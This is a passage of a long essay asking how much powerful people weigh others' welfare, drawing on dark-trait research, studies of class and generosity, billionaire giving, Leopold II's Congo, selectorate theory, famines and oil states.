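The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of the people without the trait move up each time, doubling the odds of promotion gives a final share of only 8 per cent, while if promotions are much rarer than one in ten, the share approaches 40 per cent. If the trait brings no advantage, as Anderson and colleagues found for disagreeableness, the share stays at 2 per cent. The advantage may also vary by level. A manipulative junior manager might do well with bosses who barely know him, but badly once his colleagues have had ten years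 to share their experiences of him.

The advantage also depends on how people compete for power. An office worker who betrays his friends risks his reputation, but someone competing to run a police state may have to betray his friends to survive. What holds for graduates of American universities may therefore not hold for Stalin's colleagues.

### Malevolent leaders as a long-term risk

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that malevolent people deserve specific attention from anyone concerned about humanity's future. They define malevolence by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, narcissism is an inflated sense of importance and a craving for admiration, psychopathy is callousness with little guilt or restraint, and sadism is taking pleasure in others'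 pain. The traits tend to occur together, and mild forms are common, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people who have at least some of them to an extreme degree.

Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. When men who had plotted to kill Hitler were executed, he had their deaths filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film over and over. A sadist's *w* is negative, at least for his victims, so he will give up resources to make them suffer. Technology that reduces the resources needed to help people may also reduce those needed to hurt them.

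Althaus and Baumann describe several ways malevolent leaders could damage the long-term future. People with dark traits are often obsessed with power and may be better at getting it. Once in power, they are more likely to make threats and probably less interested in peaceful bargains, which raises the risk of great-power wars and arms races. They also take more risks, so a malevolent leader of an AI project might ignore warning signs that a more careful person would act on. They may spread extremist ideologies, censor the press and weaken the institutions that could remove them. In the worst case, one of them could use advanced AI to gain lasting control of the world.

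Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking dark traits to war, extremism and weakened institutions fairly weak. The historical evidence is also partly circular. Stalin, for example, took no personality test before he gained power, so historians infer his cruelty mostly from what he did as ruler. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that observers may notice dark traits in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did more good. We can't tell how dangerous the traits are without a reliable count of malevolent leaders who did little damage, which nobody has.

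A second objection is that circumstances matter more than character. Civil war and economic collapse can bring violent people to power, and fanatical ideologies can lead ordinary officials to take part in mass murder. Althaus and Baumann agree that ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. The comparison is imperfect, because Stalin's successors inherited a party whose leaders had lived through his purges and had strong reasons to prevent more of them. Still, it suggests that leaders with similar ideologies can act very differently.

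They also reply that extra effort could do more good if spent on malevolence, because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, while very few work on keeping malevolent people out of power. That can justify studying malevolence even if it is the smaller cause, but it doesn't show that anyone has found something useful to do about it.

Someone could also object that power made these men cruel. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, but cite research finding that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. Those findings favour selection over corruption, at least for people with ordinary amounts of power.

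### Spotting malevolent people in time

One way to keep malevolent people out of power is to identify them before they gain it, but history suggests this is difficult. Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Churchill thought him a fool for it, but said that he himself was probably not wrong to trust Stalin. Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that politicians may say such things to preserve an alliance, but many famous intellectuals with no alliance to protect also admired dictators.

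Research on psychopaths may not help much, because it often studies prisoners, who were caught. A standard checklist for psychopathy combines two groups of traits. The first includes cruelty, grandiosity and manipulativeness, and the second includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that the most dangerous people have the first group without the second. These people can wait, plan and seem kind. They will also lie on questionnaires, so Althaus and Baumann want tests that are hard to fake, perhaps using the opinions of past associates or measurements of how the brain responds to others' pain.

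Even a good test would make many mistakes if governments or companies used it on everyone. If a test correctly classified 90 per cent of malevolent people and 90 per cent of everyone else, and 20 of 1,000 recruits were malevolent, it would flag 18 of those 20 but also 98 innocent people, so about five out of six accusations would be false. If the promotion example is roughly right and 29 per cent of candidates for the top jobs are malevolent, testing only those candidates would work better, because nearly four out of five accusations would be true. But the people at the top are best placed to corrupt the test, and Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could use such a test to brand its opponents psychopaths.

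They also discuss selecting embryos against extreme dark traits, but they worry that a regime might use the same technology to breed out rebelliousness, and they think it would be premature to campaign publicly for such selection.

Others have written about the subject since 2020. The EA Forum, a website for people interested in doing good effectively, has a topic page called *Risks from malevolent actors* that lists later essays on how to define and measure malevolence and on how common dark traits are. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, has a profile of the same name. It thinks work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but recommends it only sometimes because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

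Institutions can change who gains power without testing candidates. Althaus and Baumann suggest promoting democracy, reducing political instability and rewarding parties for cooperating, which would make ruthlessness less useful to a candidate. They also mention filling offices by lottery or inheritance. These methods neither screen out malevolent people nor favour them, so their share in office should match their share in the population. In the promotion example, that would mean 2 per cent at the top instead of 29. A good selection process could reduce the share further.

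## How much the rich give away

A rich person can give away money she will never miss and make a stranger's year much better, so how much rich people give is some evidence of *w*, the weight they put on other people's welfare. It is only indirect evidence about the powerful, because someone can be rich without having authority over anyone, like a retired dentist with two million euros. Psychologists usually study the generosity of the rich through social class, or socioeconomic status, which combines income or wealth with education and the prestige of a person's job.

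### Expensive cars and a jar of sweets

The best-known findings come from *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), which reported seven studies in which people of higher class behaved less ethically. In one, a member of the team waited at a marked crossing in California, where the law requires drivers to give way. An observer scored the status of each approaching car from 1 to 5 by its make, age and appearance, and noted whether the driver stopped. Of 152 drivers, 35 per cent did not stop, and the odds of driving through rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each step up the scale.

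That estimate is uncertain, because anything from 1.02 to 2.1 would fit the data and only five cars fell into the bottom category. The same observer judged both the car and the driver, and people may be biased about the rich. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, which surveyed 2,110 Americans, found that respondents considered unethical behaviour less acceptable and more harmful when the person responsible had high status.

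Another of the seven studies tested whether high rank causes the bad behaviour. Some participants compared themselves with people who had the least money, education and respect, which made them feel high up, while others compared themselves with people who had the most. The experimenter then showed them a jar of sweets, supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory, and said they could take some. Those who felt high up took 1.17 sweets on average and the others took 0.60 (*d* = 0.57). But the experiment did not make anyone richer, and a difference of about half a sweet is weak evidence for a theory of the upper class.

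Piff and colleagues argue that money makes people independent of others, which leads them to put their own interests first and to see greed as acceptable. If so, people who no longer depended on others would care less about them, and would also have one less reason to treat them well.

Doubts about the evidence began almost at once. Discover's *rich people may not be so unethical* describes a letter in which the psychologist Gregory Francis called the results too good to be believed, because all seven studies succeeded despite being fairly small. If each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, for example, all seven would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. Failed studies or analyses may therefore have gone unreported.

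Greitemeyer (2023), in *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior*, observed drivers at crossings in a small Austrian city and rated their cars using Piff's scheme. Of 374 drivers, 19 per cent failed to stop. The status of the car made no significant difference, although the confidence interval only just includes an effect as large as Piff's. Greitemeyer also observed 365 drivers at an unmarked crossing in Innsbruck, where stopping was only a courtesy. About half stopped, and drivers of expensive cars were no less likely to do so.

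Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, repeated both of Piff's traffic studies, including one at a junction where drivers could cut off other cars, and found no link between status and unethical driving in either. Paul Smeets, one of the researchers, told Stofberg (2023), in *Replication of research*, that they saw no difference in Maastricht, Aachen, Rotterdam or Berkeley.

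Piff's laboratory findings have not held up much better. In one study, participants imagined hiring someone for a job that they knew would soon disappear, and higher-class participants said they were less likely to tell the applicant the truth. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, included the same task in a project with 33,536 participants. In the United States, France and India, higher-class people were slightly more honest than others and also felt more entitled. In Switzerland, they did not clearly differ in honesty and did not feel more entitled. It seems that people can believe they deserve more than others without being more willing to lie to them, at least in an imaginary negotiation.

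### Letters to the wrong address

In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) tested whether people would help a stranger, using a better measure than imaginary negotiations or traffic offences, which are both poor ones. They picked 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor households, with average wealth of about €27,000, in a medium-sized Dutch city. Someone in a postal uniform then delivered to each household a letter addressed to a man called Joost, who lived elsewhere in the city.

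The envelopes were semi-transparent, so anyone could see a postcard on which Joost's grandfather said he was sending money. Half held a €5 or €20 note. The others held a bank-transfer card for the same amount, which only Joost could use. The households could send the letter on by dropping it into a street postbox, and didn't know anyone was studying them.

| What the household received | Rich households that posted it | Poor households that posted it |
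|---|---|---|
| Joost's letter, with cash | 77% | 28% |
| Joost's letter, with a transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| A request to post an envelope for a €20 reward | 69% | 60% |

Poor people need the money more, which could explain some of the missing cash but not the missing cards, which were worthless to everyone except Joost. Poor households may also have had too much on their minds. The share of letters they returned fell by about 8 percentage points with each week since payday, while rich households showed no such decline. Even at payday, and after allowing for the distance to a postbox, rich households were 31 percentage points more likely to return a card.

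Andreoni and colleagues could not explain the rest, although they ruled out several possibilities. The post was reliable, since 84 of the 85 letters they posted correctly from the same neighbourhoods arrived. In a survey of 45 social-housing tenants, 89 per cent knew that they could use a street postbox. The third row of the table comes from a separate test of 90 households with a €20 reward for posting a letter, in which the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Poor households could evidently post a letter when they had something to gain. Rich households posted fewer letters for the reward than they had posted for Joost, perhaps because they cared more about his grandfather's card than about €20.

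Survey respondents estimated that reposting a letter would take them three minutes. The rich households therefore faced almost the same choice that powerful people would face in a world of abundance, where helping others takes almost no sacrifice and nobody is watching. Most of them helped, but about one in seven did not send on a card that was useless to them, perhaps out of indifference or perhaps only because people lose letters.

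### Generosity across many studies

*Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Balliet, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,106 effects from 471 studies, with 2.34 million participants in 60 societies. People of higher class were slightly more prosocial (*r* = .065, 95 per cent interval .055 to .075). On the assumptions used earlier for rank and feelings of power, about 52 per cent of people in the upper half by class are also in the upper half by prosociality, so class barely predicts how prosocial someone is.

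The link between class and helping was stronger for real sacrifices of money, time or effort (*r* = .079) than for stated intentions (.039). Wu and colleagues conclude that the classes differ more in their ability to help than in their desire to. A given favour has a lower cost *c* for richer people, so more of them do it, even if their *w* is the same as everyone else's.

Other evidence depends on which households researchers count. Piff and colleagues cite American survey data in which upper-class households gave a smaller share of their income to charity. But *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* found that the share rises with income once the figures include households that give nothing, as Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) point out in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*. Leaving those households out makes the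 poor look more generous, because a poor family that gives at all may give a large part of what it has.

Stark and colleagues also re-analysed part of Wu's data, using 245 studies of what people actually did. They separated help that costs money from help that doesn't, and direct contact with the person in need from help at a distance. Class made the most difference to costly help at a distance, such as donating to charity (*r* = .12). For free help at a distance, such as volunteering, the correlation was .08. When people dealt directly with the person they were helping, it was .02 whether or not the help cost money. (The table of these results has its totals for costly and free help the wrong way round, but a separate regression also finds a stronger link when help costs money.)

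They think richer people can afford to give more, while working-class people depend more on one another and so feel a stronger obligation to someone in front of them. For example, a man whose neighbour fixes his boiler will lend that neighbour his van. This dependence explanation is kinder than the one about rulers and their supporters, but it has the same weakness, because people who can pay a plumber have less reason to get to know their neighbours.

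Wu and colleagues also found that class was linked with prosocial behaviour in public (*r* = .065) but hardly at all in private (.016). Similarly, people with power behaved better when others could see them. Wu (2025) suggests in an article for her institute, *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, that richer people may care more about the reputation they gain, but warns that only a few studies addressed the question. Batruch and colleagues tested this idea directly in all four countries by having people share raffle tickets in public or in private, and found no sign that class mattered more in public. Joost's letters are also evidence against a purely reputational explanation, since nobody would have known who posted them.

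### Millionaires, law students and technology founders

Most of the people in these studies were not rich. Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, recruited Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank and had them divide €100 with a stranger. When the stranger was poor, the millionaires on average gave away most of the money. People dividing money in such experiments, known as dictator games, usually give much less. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites an average of 28 per cent across 616 versions of the game.

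The millionaires also gave more to poor strangers who had to accept whatever they got than to those who could reject the offer. If they gave mainly because they feared rejection, they should have given more to the strangers who could reject the offer. They may have seen the first game as charity and the second as a negotiation.

Future elites look less generous. *The distributional preferences of an elite* (Fisman and colleagues, 2015) studied students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to run American institutions. The students divided money many times at different exchange rates, so that a dollar given up might bring the other person two dollars in one round and 50 cents in another. Someone who wants equality will give up more when the rate is bad, because the other person would otherwise end up far behind, while someone who wants the largest total will give money up when the rate is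 good and keep it when the rate is bad.

Compared with a broad sample of Americans, the Yale students put more weight on their own payoff and cared more about the total payoff than about equality. Students who cared more about equality were also more likely to take jobs at non-profit organisations, so their choices reflected more than how they treat small sums. Someone who cares about the total may still give generously if giving is cheap, but won't much mind if the benefits go to people who already have plenty.

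Technology founders are the elite group most similar to the people who run AI companies. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed these founders and found that they supported redistribution through taxes and public spending, which many rich Americans oppose, but were conservative about regulation, including rules about how firms treat their workers.

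The survey doesn't establish that founders would rather give up money than control, though it could be read that way. A person can sincerely believe that regulation makes everyone poorer, and Broockman and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to founders' general outlook, not just their financial interests. Respondents can also support a tax in a survey without having to pay it. Still, someone with these views might pay generously for other people's welfare while refusing them any say in how he runs his company, and they would then depend on his continued willingness to pay.

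### Billionaires and their promises

Billionaires' actual giving is stronger evidence of their concern for others than survey answers are. Forbes magazine scores the 400 richest Americans on the share of their wealth they have given away over their lifetimes, from 1 for less than 1 per cent to 5 for 20 per cent or more. It tries to count only money that has reached working charities, not money still held in a donor's own foundation. In its lists from the early 2020s, far more people scored 1 than 5.

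Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010 to persuade billionaires to promise more than half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise is not legally binding. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American think tank, reviewed the results in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). It found that only one couple among the original American signatories still alive, Laura and John Arnold, had already given enough to fulfil the pledge. It judged that eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise. Most of the original signatories who were still billionaires had become much richer.

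Signatories can reply that the pledge allows giving by will, so no living signatory has broken it. They can also point out that someone can give a lot and still get richer. Suppose someone signs with $10 billion, earns 7 per cent a year, and gives away 3 per cent of the fortune at the end of each year. After 15 years he has given away $6.3 billion, more than half of what he had when he signed, and has $17.5 billion left, 75 per cent more than he started with.

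The critics have a better argument about foundations. The institute found that most of the signatories' giving went to private foundations, which donors often control. American law requires most private foundations to spend only about 5 per cent of their assets each year, so much of the money may stay invested for decades. A donor who puts a billion dollars into his foundation can no longer spend it on himself, but he keeps a good deal of the power that came with it because he can still decide which schools, laboratories and hospitals get the money.

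### Why people can be generous in a game and keep a fortune

Someone might give away all of the €100 in an experiment and almost none of a fortune, which is odd given how *w* is defined. Suppose that an extra euro is worth half as much to a person with twice the wealth. It is then worth 50 times as much to someone with €20,000 as to someone with €1 million, so a millionaire will give the poorer person the whole €100 if her *w* is above 1/50, or 0.02. A billionaire with a *w* of 0.02 would keep giving to people who have €20,000 until he had only €1 million left.

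Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, did nearly that, giving away about $8 billion and keeping about $2 million. He is famous for it because hardly anyone else has done anything similar. Either most billionaires put far less weight on strangers than the Dutch millionaires seemed to, or something other than *w* explains much of what they keep.

One likely reason is that the millionaires didn't think of the €100 as really theirs, since an experimenter had just handed it to them. *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* reports that dictators gave about 37 per cent after luck had doubled their money, compared with 27 per cent when it stayed the same. In other experiments, people gave less when they felt more entitled to the money or thought of it as their own. A founder who has spent thirty years building a company probably feels that he earned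 his shares.

In a game, the millionaire also has to divide the money immediately, with a particular poor person on the other side and a researcher who will see the decision. A billionaire can wait until next year to give, when he will know more about which charities work and may have more to give. These are good reasons to wait, but they will still apply next year, so he could keep postponing. He may also give little because he doubts that his money would do much good, even if he cares a great deal.

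Warren Buffett wrote in his Giving Pledge that he would give away more than 99 per cent of his wealth and that his family would still have everything they needed or wanted. If he was right, the last few billions of a fortune add almost nothing to its owner's comfort. But they may keep him at the top of a ranking of the rich, and a founder's shares often carry the votes that keep him in charge of his company. No dictator game has tested whether people will give up such status or control.

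## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 until he died in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he was also the sole ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa more than seventy times the size of Belgium. The Congo belonged to him personally, and the Belgian parliament did not control it.

While Belgians gained labour laws and votes, Leopold's agents in the Congo took hostages and killed people to make others collect rubber. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because both places had the same ruler. Writers debating the control of AI in 2026 have used the example too. Leopold's character alone can't explain the contrast, since he ruled both countries. Corruption by power can't easily explain it either, unless absolute power over the Congolese changed how he felt about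 them and nobody else. The difference in how much he depended on each population could explain it, but so could several other differences between the two countries.

### The king of the Belgians

In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament, which he openly regretted, though he twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked. Bueno de Mesquita nevertheless describes him as an excellent king. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day. Early in his reign, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote. From 1893 all adult men could, although richer and better-educated men had extra votes.

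Bueno de Mesquita gives Leopold too much credit for some of Belgium's reforms. He lists compulsory primary schooling among the king's reforms, but Belgium did not make school compulsory until 1914, five years after Leopold's death. The public works of 1886 came after the army had put down strikes and riots, and parliament extended the vote during a general strike.

### The owner of the Congo

Leopold obtained the Congo partly by convincing other European governments that he wanted to end the slave trade there. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* explains that Britain, France and Germany agreed in order to avoid a conflict with one another. Leopold never visited the Congo. At first the state lost money, but the invention of the pneumatic tyre around 1890 created a huge demand for rubber, and rubber vines grew wild in the Congo's forests. Leopold claimed the land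 and its products for the state and granted large areas to private companies. He held a majority stake in the two biggest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise.

One or two European agents ran each of the companies' posts. They counted the men in nearby villages and demanded about 4 kg of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, gathering this much took about ten days out of every fourteen. Agents earned more when they collected more rubber, and they enforced the quotas with armed guards. The companies usually recruited these guards from other regions so that they would be willing to hurt the villagers.

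If a man fell short of his rubber quota, the guards might whip him, imprison him, hold his family hostage or kill him. They also imprisoned village chiefs. Records from July 1902 list 44 chiefs in prison around a single post. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to show that they had not wasted it. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, adds that when villages repeatedly missed their quotas, troops massacred the inhabitants and burned their crops. In November 1903 the state limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but officials could still decide how much rubber counted as 40 hours, and Brussels told them that revenue should keep rising.

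Nobody knows how many people died. Estimates of the fall in population range from about 1.2 million to 10 million. The highest, in Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost*, is based on the first census, which put the population at about 10 million in 1924, and on evidence that roughly half the population had been lost. But much of this evidence came from the rubber districts, where losses were probably worst. Jan Vansina, a historian whose earlier work had supported the estimate, later concluded that the Kuba people had grown in number until about 1900 and then declined by a quarter by 1919, mainly because of disease.

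Colonial officials' impressions are also a poor guide to how far the population fell. Sanderson (2000), in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité*, found that a fear of depopulation ran through Belgian colonial writing on the subject. In his doctoral thesis, he instead estimated the population of 1885 from the ages and sexes of people in later surveys. He has since estimated that the population fell by one to five million, with the low end the most plausible. Even a fall of one million would be around a tenth of the population.

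These figures are estimates of population loss, not counts of killings, although Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. A population also shrinks when people die of disease, flee or have fewer children, but some of those losses were consequences of Leopold's rule. Roes points out that men who had to look for rubber neglected their farms, and that hungry, exhausted people were more likely to die of sleeping sickness or smallpox.

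### Selectorate theory

Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo with selectorate theory, which he developed with Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that all rulers want to stay in power and, once that is secure, to control as much money as they can. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and some chance of joining the ruler's supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. The selectorate can be much larger than the winning coalition. In a dictatorship with rigged elections, for example, any citizen has some chance of becoming influential, but the dictator may need the support of only a few generals and police chiefs (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001).

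A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or a mining licence, or with public goods, such as clean water, which everyone else receives too. Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100 million in a country of 10 million people. If he spends it all on public goods, each inhabitant gets a benefit worth 200.

| What each supporter receives | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
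| If the whole budget goes on private rewards | 100,000 | 20 |
| If the whole budget goes on public goods | 200 | 200 |

A coalition of 1,000 will much prefer private rewards, even though public goods would be worth 2 billion to the country, while a coalition of 5 million will prefer public goods. The two are equally attractive to a coalition of 500,000, since 100 million divided among them is 200 each.

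The size of the coalition also affects how much the ruler can keep for himself. Suppose a rival offers the small coalition the whole budget for one year, or 100,000 each, if they help him take over. After that he will choose his regular supporters from a selectorate of a million people, so each of those who helped him has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them. If a settled ruler pays each supporter *x* a year and supporters look ten years ahead, they will stay loyal as long as

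10*x* ≥ 100,000 + 9 × *x* / 1,000

This gives an *x* of about 10,009, so the ruler can buy the loyalty of all 1,000 for about 10 million a year and do what he likes with the other 90 million.

The large coalition is harder to satisfy, because its members will continue to enjoy public goods whoever is in charge. If a settled ruler provides public goods worth *y* to each person every year, and a rival offers 200 for the first year, supporters stay loyal only if

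10*y* ≥ 200 + 9*y*

So *y* must be at least 200, which takes the entire budget. This ruler will provide clean water even if he doesn't care whether anyone has it. The ruler with the small coalition could also provide it with his spare 90 million. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as an autocrat who governed in the public interest, but he thinks few autocrats do. The weight *w* that a ruler puts on other people's welfare matters much more when he has 90 million to spend as he pleases.

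In the Congo, Leopold needed the support of only a few armed men and company agents, while in Belgium he had to work with ministers who needed votes. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo gives a better idea of what Leopold was really like, because he had inherited Belgium's institutions but chose the Congo's himself. Roes suggests that greed was only part of his motivation. Leopold also had imperial ambitions, and he spent heavily on expeditions towards the Nile and on grand buildings in Belgium.

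The theory fits Belgium less well than Bueno de Mesquita suggests. For much of Leopold's reign, only about 2 per cent of Belgians could vote, and they could not vote out the king. The reforms of 1886 and 1889 helped workers and children who had no vote. But workers could strike and riot, so Belgium's rulers still needed their labour and obedience.

Leopold needed Congolese labour too. He reportedly called cutting off hands idiotic, because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. His need for workers didn't protect them, because his agents could force them to work. The dependence explanation therefore needs the qualification that people are safer when a ruler needs something from them that they can refuse to give. Similarly, in selectorate theory, rulers who can live on money from natural resources, as in oil states, have less reason to keep a large coalition happy.

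### Racism, distance, rubber and quotas

Racism rather than institutions could explain the contrast, if Leopold cared somewhat about white Belgians and not at all about black Congolese. Bueno de Mesquita tests this by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who seized power in 1965 and ruled for over thirty years. Mobutu was the same race as his subjects, but he also relied on a small coalition, stole vast amounts of foreign aid and, on the figures Bueno de Mesquita uses, was responsible for hundreds of thousands of murders. This is good evidence that a ruler with a small coalition can be brutal without racism, but it doesn't show that racism made little difference under Leopold, whose rule may have killed many times more people.

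The French Congo is harder to explain without racism. All adult men in France could vote, yet France granted similar concessions in its own part of the Congo, and at least one company there copied Leopold's system. Institutions may explain why rulers look after the people they answer to, and Africans had no say in choosing the French government, so selectorate theory can accommodate this case. But Africans had no say largely because of their race.

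Distance and secrecy can't explain why the abuse lasted so long, though they could explain how it began without Leopold's knowledge, and they certainly helped him hide it from Belgians. In 1890 George Washington Williams, an American who had travelled in the Congo, published an open letter to Leopold describing what he had seen, and missionaries reported atrocities throughout the 1890s. A ruler who cared about the Congolese would at least have wanted to know whether the reports were true, but Leopold's administration paid for favourable publicity and changed little.

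The price of rubber explains the timing of the violence better than Leopold's authority over the Congo or his subjects' race does. Both were the same in 1886 as in 1896, but the violence grew when rubber became valuable. The state's income from its lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901. A high price alone does not lead to forced labour, however, because an employer who wants more rubber has to offer higher wages if workers are free to refuse.

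Finally, paying agents by results might have caused a lot of violence even under a well-meaning but inattentive owner. Roes thinks historians have focused too much on Leopold's character. He describes a weak and underfunded state in a region that slave raiders had already disrupted, where officials, guards and their local allies used violence for many reasons and usually went unpunished.

Lowes and Montero try to isolate the effect of the rubber companies by comparing places just inside the old boundaries of Abir and Anversoise with places just outside. The boundaries followed river basins that Europeans had hardly explored, and the land and people on either side seem to have been similar beforehand. Leopold ruled Africans on both sides, at the same distance from Brussels. Yet people inside the boundaries now have less education, less wealth and worse health. Their village chiefs provide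 fewer public services and are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. People whose families come from inside are also more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because they have had to rely on each other instead of their chiefs.

The companies' methods therefore did lasting damage beyond that of Leopold's rule in general. But this hardly excuses Leopold, who granted the concessions, profited from them and could have changed how agents were paid. The agents' incentives explain how his indifference in Brussels could hurt so many people in the Congo.

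### How the abuse was curbed

Many Congolese fought back, and in some areas they kept Leopold's state out for years. Leopold was more vulnerable to European opinion, because he held the Congo with the consent of other governments and still had to deal with the Belgian parliament. Edmund Morel, a British campaigner, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo but took little back except weapons. He realised that nobody could be paying the workers properly.

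In 1903 Roger Casement, a British consul, travelled through the Congo to investigate, and Britain published his report early the next year. One witness told Casement that guards had tied his father to a tree and shot him, and later beheaded his mother. Morel's Congo Reform Association publicised such accounts and showed audiences photographs of mutilated people. Leopold responded by appointing a commission of enquiry, but in 1905 it confirmed many of the accusations. Under pressure at home and abroad, Belgium took the Congo from him in November 1908.

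Annexation was only part of the reason the rubber system ended. Abir and Anversoise had already left in 1906, when their areas had almost run out of rubber. Roes notes that African resistance and population loss also helped end the system in some places before 1908, while forced collection continued afterwards in others. Belgium gradually replaced the labour tax with taxes in money and reduced the worst physical abuse. The Congo's new rulers had to answer to Belgian voters but not to the Congolese, and coercion remained part of colonial rule.

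### Famine in India

In India, the government changed while the people it ruled stayed much the same. Famines killed millions under British rule in the late nineteenth century, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed another two to three million. India became independent in 1947 and soon introduced elections in which every adult could vote. It has not had a famine on that scale since. The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the Bengal famine as a child, claimed more generally in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine.

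Sen argues that famines are cheap to prevent. They seldom affect more than a tenth of the population, and the victims often starve because they can't afford food, even when there is enough in the country. He found that wartime inflation in Bengal had made rice too expensive for rural labourers, although the harvest was not exceptionally bad. Other economists think he underestimated the shortage. A government can save such people by paying them to build roads or dig wells. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, public works employed nearly five million people at their peak, and there was no mass starvation.

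In 1943 the War Cabinet in London rejected or cut several requests to ship grain to India because it wanted the ships for the war. Yet even a ruler with a small *w* should help if helping takes so little. Bengal's labourers couldn't vote the War Cabinet out. Sen thinks that elected governments act because opposition parties and newspapers would hold them responsible for the deaths. Even colonial officials did more after *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, published photographs of the starving.

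Independence also replaced foreign rulers with Indian ones, who might have cared more about Indians. China's experience suggests that this would not have been enough to prevent famine. Its communist rulers were Chinese, but they faced no competitive elections or free press, and a famine that began in the late 1950s killed tens of millions. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and nobody could safely contradict them in public.

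Critics reply that governments can prevent famine without democracy. British officials in India drew up famine codes in the 1880s, with relief works much like Maharashtra's, and major famines became rare in the decades before 1943. The political scientist Olivier Rubin argues that elected governments have also presided over famines, in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can answer that relatively few people died, or that some of these democracies barely functioned. But if they exclude every awkward case, Sen's claim becomes true by definition. The weaker claim that elections and a free press make mass starvation less likely is much easier to defend.

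Elections have done less about ordinary hunger than about famine. An Indian minister who could lose his seat over a famine was unlikely to lose it over children who died of malnutrition in a normal year. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years or so it caused more extra deaths than China's great famine had.

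## Oil states, where rulers need little from their people

Most governments depend on taxes, so they need people who earn enough to be worth taxing and who will usually pay without being forced. A government that sells oil needs far fewer such people, because a few thousand workers, many of them foreigners, can produce enough to pay for an army and palaces. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income a rentier state. The resource curse is the claim that this income makes government worse, for example by keeping autocrats in power or letting them neglect schools and clinics.

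Oil money lets a ruler neglect schools, but it doesn't explain why he would want to, since he still gains by educating workers if they will pay more in tax than their schooling cost. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, describe formal models in which a ruler with oil neglects education because growth in the rest of the economy matters less to him and because educated people are better at organising against him.

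Oil also gives a ruler more to lose if he falls from power. Suppose that schools in one province would bring him 2 million a year more than he spends on them, but would also raise his chance of losing power by one percentage point. If holding power is worth 100 million to him, his expected loss is 1 million, so he builds the schools. If oil makes power worth 1 billion, his expected loss is 10 million, so he doesn't build them.

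An older theory predicts the opposite, that rulers with oil will spend generously on their people to keep them quiet. Some rulers with oil do this, while others spend little on their people.

### Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, fits the grimmer prediction. Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979, and foreign companies found large amounts of oil offshore in the mid-1990s. Output per head was around $20,000 in 2008, according to the World Bank, which was more than Poland's. Yet Eibl and Hertog report that the vast majority of people still live in abject poverty and that the country hardly has a state apart from its security services.

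President Obiang's small entourage controls the money in Equatorial Guinea. In 2004 a US Senate investigation found that Riggs Bank in Washington had held as much as $700 million at a time for the country's government, its officials and their families. French courts later convicted Obiang's son, his vice-president, of laundering embezzled public money.

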